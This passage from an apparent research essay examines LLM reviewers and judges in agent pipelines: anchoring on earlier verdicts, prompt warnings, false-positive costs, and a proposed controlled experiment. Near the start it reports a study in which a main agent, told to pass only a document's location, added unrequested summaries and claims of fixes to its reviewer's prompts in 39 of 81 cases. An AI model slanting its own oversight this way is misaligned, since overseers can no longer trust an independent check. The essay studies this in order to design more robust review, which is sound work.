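Keeping earlier findings out of a prompt can be difficult when another agent writes the prompt. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied logs of their own projects, in which a main agent called a separate reviewer to check plans and other documents. The main agent was supposed to give the reviewer only the document's location and its stage in the project. But in 39 of 81 recorded prompts, it added other text, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them.

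Abdo and Brom also found six cases in which a reviewer reported a serious problem after the previous review of the same document had reported none. Revisions made between the two reviews may have introduced some of these problems. The added text is a good reason to have a fixed script assemble the reviewer's prompt, because telling the main agent to leave out earlier findings may not be enough.

### Can an instruction replace the separate check?

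A sentence in the prompt is much cheaper than another call. Three studies from 2026 tested such instructions, with apparently conflicting results.

| Study and task | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, grading one summary | Disregard earlier scores | Drop in grade went from 0.43 to 0.46 |
| The same study, compliance labels | The same warning | Loss of accuracy went from 7.8 points to 0 |
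| Brown and colleagues, agents' records | Earlier reviews may be unreliable, so reach your own conclusion | Harmful flips fell from 18% to 5%, helpful ones from 30% to 12% |
| Liu and Gao, code audits | Treat assurances as claims to verify | Detection rose by 18 points at first, then by a non-significant 8 on new functions |

Whether the warning failed on the summary depends partly on the baseline. With no earlier score in the prompt, GPT-4.1's grade was 4.25 under the ordinary prompt and 4.50 with the warning. With an earlier score, the grades were 3.82 and 4.04. The warning didn't help if the baseline is 4.50, but if it is 4.25, the warning cut the drop by about half, from 0.43 to 0.20. The summary had no correct grade, so there is no way to tell from this experiment which baseline is better.

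The estimated loss with compliance labels is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so the warning's results on the two tasks may be closer than they look.

Only Liu and Gao retested their best instruction on new cases. The guard line was also the best of four remedies, so a retest might shrink its advantage too. Brown and colleagues call their results an optimistic bound because they wrote the line knowing that the false note would come from an authority. The line might work less well against a kind of note they hadn't expected.

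The instructions also require different amounts of work. A model can simply disregard an expert's verdict, but to verify an assurance it has to search the code for a check that may not exist. In Liu and Gao's experiments, even printing the contradicting line beside a false note didn't help, so asking for verification in a prompt evidently doesn't ensure that the model does it. The difference in work could explain why the guard line worked better than the reworded assurances, but the studies also used different models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-chat).

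An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving one model the same programs with an earlier score, an expert's verdict or an analyser's assurance, and combining each with all three instructions. Each kind of earlier opinion would have to be right in some cases and wrong in others. Otherwise, an instruction that made the model ignore every earlier opinion would look ideal. In the meantime, a warning is worth including where earlier verdicts are unreliable, because it adds only about 6% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but it does not replace the separate check.

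### What the extra calls cost

Merging two lists of findings also merges their false positives. Song (2026) measured this in *More Rounds, More Noise*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and the same 30 pieces of work as in the other experiments, but a more lenient program for matching findings to errors. A second review in a fresh session raised the average number of planted errors found from 2.6 to 3.1 out of five. Complaints that matched no planted error rose from 5.2 to 9.7, or about ten more for each additional planted error found. Some of these complaints may have been about real errors that nobody had planted.

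Song attributes the extra complaints to pressure on later reviewers to find something new. That pressure can't explain this result, because the second session had no information about the first. A simpler explanation is that every review produces some false positives, and these vary from one review to the next.

Precision fell from 30% to 17%, partly because second reports of the same error were counted as wrong. If the merge removed these duplicates, precision would still fall, from about 34% to 24%.

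The harm from false positives also depends on how many programs are faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates that if 10% of programs have a defect, 35% to 59% of rejected programs would be correct, depending on how the researchers settle disputed cases. If 30% have a defect, the range is 12% to 27%. Asking reviewers to explain the fault and propose a fix, rather than give only a verdict, raised the share of correct programs they rejected by 5.4 percentage points. The proposed pipeline can't avoid this request entirely, because a separate call needs a specific claim to check.

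Asking the same question again removes few of these mistakes. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers judged some correct programs twice and reversed only 28 of 167 initial rejections. Filtering by the reviewers' own severity labels doesn't work well either. In Song's comparison of models, keeping only findings rated major or critical would have dropped 30% of the planted errors that reviewers from other companies found, and kept 55% of their complaints that matched no planted error.

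The pipeline can save calls by rereading only the code changes in which it has confirmed a flaw. For 1,000 changes, the first three calls would each run 1,000 times. If they confirmed a flaw in 300 changes, running the remaining three calls on only those would bring the total to 3,900 instead of 6,000. The other 700 changes would not get a second look, but they have no known flaw that could cause the reviewer to miss another.

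More computation doesn't always improve a review. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on the records of a simulated customer-support agent. A majority vote of three readings raised the time per record from 10 to 30 seconds without a measurable gain. The judge had the most trouble with invented promises in the agent's final reply. In most of the cases of this fault that the vote got wrong, all three readings had missed it. A checking call at least gives the model a different question instead of repeating the same one, as a vote does.

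### Should the pipeline hide earlier reports?

The case for hiding an earlier report from the reviewer is strongest when the report is only a score or verdict, because it gives the reviewer nothing to check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends leaving irrelevant scores and revision history out of the prompt, since none of the instructions it tested worked reliably enough to recommend in general. Hiding the earlier report also keeps the two reviews more independent, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

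But hiding earlier conclusions also removes useful information. When Liu and Gao removed an analyser's assurances, their model detected fewer flaws in the cases where the assurances had been true. Brown and colleagues argue that judges should see an earlier verdict and weigh it against their own evidence, because about a third of the helpful changes of verdict came from a new and decisive check.

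Song's experiment gives more direct evidence for showing second reviewers earlier material. Some of them saw the first reviewer's questions and the answers from a model acting as the author. They found almost as many new errors as reviewers who saw only the work (0.37 versus 0.43 per piece) and added fewer false positives (3.2 versus 4.5). Their overall score was significantly better, though still lower than that of a single review. The answers may have cleared up points that a fresh reader would have complained about, but in a pilot some reviewers criticised the answers instead of the work. The second reviewers did not see the first reviewer's list of flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing it would have the same benefit.

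There is less reason to hide from the reviewer what the work is supposed to do. When Song withheld the original request, F1 rose by 3.0 and 2.2 points for two Gemini models and fell by 0.2 for the stronger GPT-5.4, but Song did not test whether these small changes could be due to chance. OpenAI's code reviewer did better with access to the whole project. The reviewer should therefore have the requirements and the surrounding code from the first call.

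The best compromise is to withhold earlier flags and verdicts from the first reviewer and show them in later calls, which can still use any helpful information they contain. This takes one more call than showing everything at the start. If a team can run only one call, showing the earlier report makes more sense if its source is usually right and gives reasons that the reviewer can check.

### A test with four versions of each program

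None of this shows whether language models miss a second flaw because of the first. A direct test needs versions of the same program that differ only in their flaws. Let A be the missing bounds check and B the password. The results in the table are invented to show how the comparisons work. The test counts false complaints, meaning any complaints about sound code, in the versions without the password.

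| Version | Reviews that report the password | Reviews with a false complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flaw | 1% | 30% |
| A only | 1% | 20% |
| B only | 60% | not used |
| Both | 50% | not used |
| Both, with A flagged | 40% | not used |

The effect of A's presence is the difference between "B only" and "both", or 10 percentage points. The effect of the flag is the difference between "both" and "both, with A flagged", another 10 points. These comparisons should include every review, whether or not the model reported A, because strong reviewers are more likely to find both flaws. Comparing how often the model reports A in "A only" and in "both" also shows whether the password makes it miss the bounds check.

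The versions without the password show whether A has made the model worse at finding flaws or only stricter about reporting them. In the table, adding A lowers false complaints from 30% to 20%. d′ is 0.78 without A and 0.84 with it, so the model distinguishes flawed from sound code about as well as before and has mainly become stricter. If false complaints had stayed at 30%, d′ would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.52, which would mean the model had become worse at finding flaws. Checking the flag's effect the same way requires a sixth version, with only A present and flagged.

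Mohammadi's test shows why the clean versions are necessary. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't have seen them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the records with these faults, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate on the clean versions from the rate on the faulty ones, which brings this judge's score on those faults to zero.

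The versions have to match closely. The repair to line 40 should not move line 150, and the flawless version of line 150 could read the password from a protected setting instead of containing it. The experimenter should run each program to confirm that the flaws are present only in the intended versions. Whoever scores the reviews should not know which version the model read, and should count a flaw as found only if the review identifies the right line and describes the flaw correctly.

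#### How many programs?

If each version uses different programs, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives about 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so a reasonable target is 390 programs per version, or 1,950 for all five.

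Using the same programs in every version usually needs fewer. The number then depends on D, the share of programs in which the model reports the password in one version but not the other:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the model stops catching the password in 15% of programs and starts catching it in 5%. Then D, the share of programs whose two versions give different results, is 0.20, and the test needs about 157 programs in five versions each, or 785 reviews. If the results for the two versions were unrelated, D would be 0.50 and the test would need about 392 programs, so pairing would not reduce the number of programs needed for any one comparison. A small pilot could estimate D first.

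Reading each program many times would give a more precise detection rate for that program, but 100 readings of 20 programs can't replace 157 different programs, because the results might depend on something peculiar to those 20. Detecting a fall of 5 points takes about four times as many programs as detecting a fall of 10, if D stays the same.

The same programs can test the pipeline. It should be compared with six ordinary reviews merged together, which use the same number of calls, because six reviews would find more flaws than one even if flags and first flaws had no effect. The test should compare recall, false positives, the number of calls, and the length of the prompts and answers. A third group could run the pipeline without the repair and use the saved call for another fresh reading. If that group found the password as often as the full pipeline did, the repair step would not be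 worth keeping.
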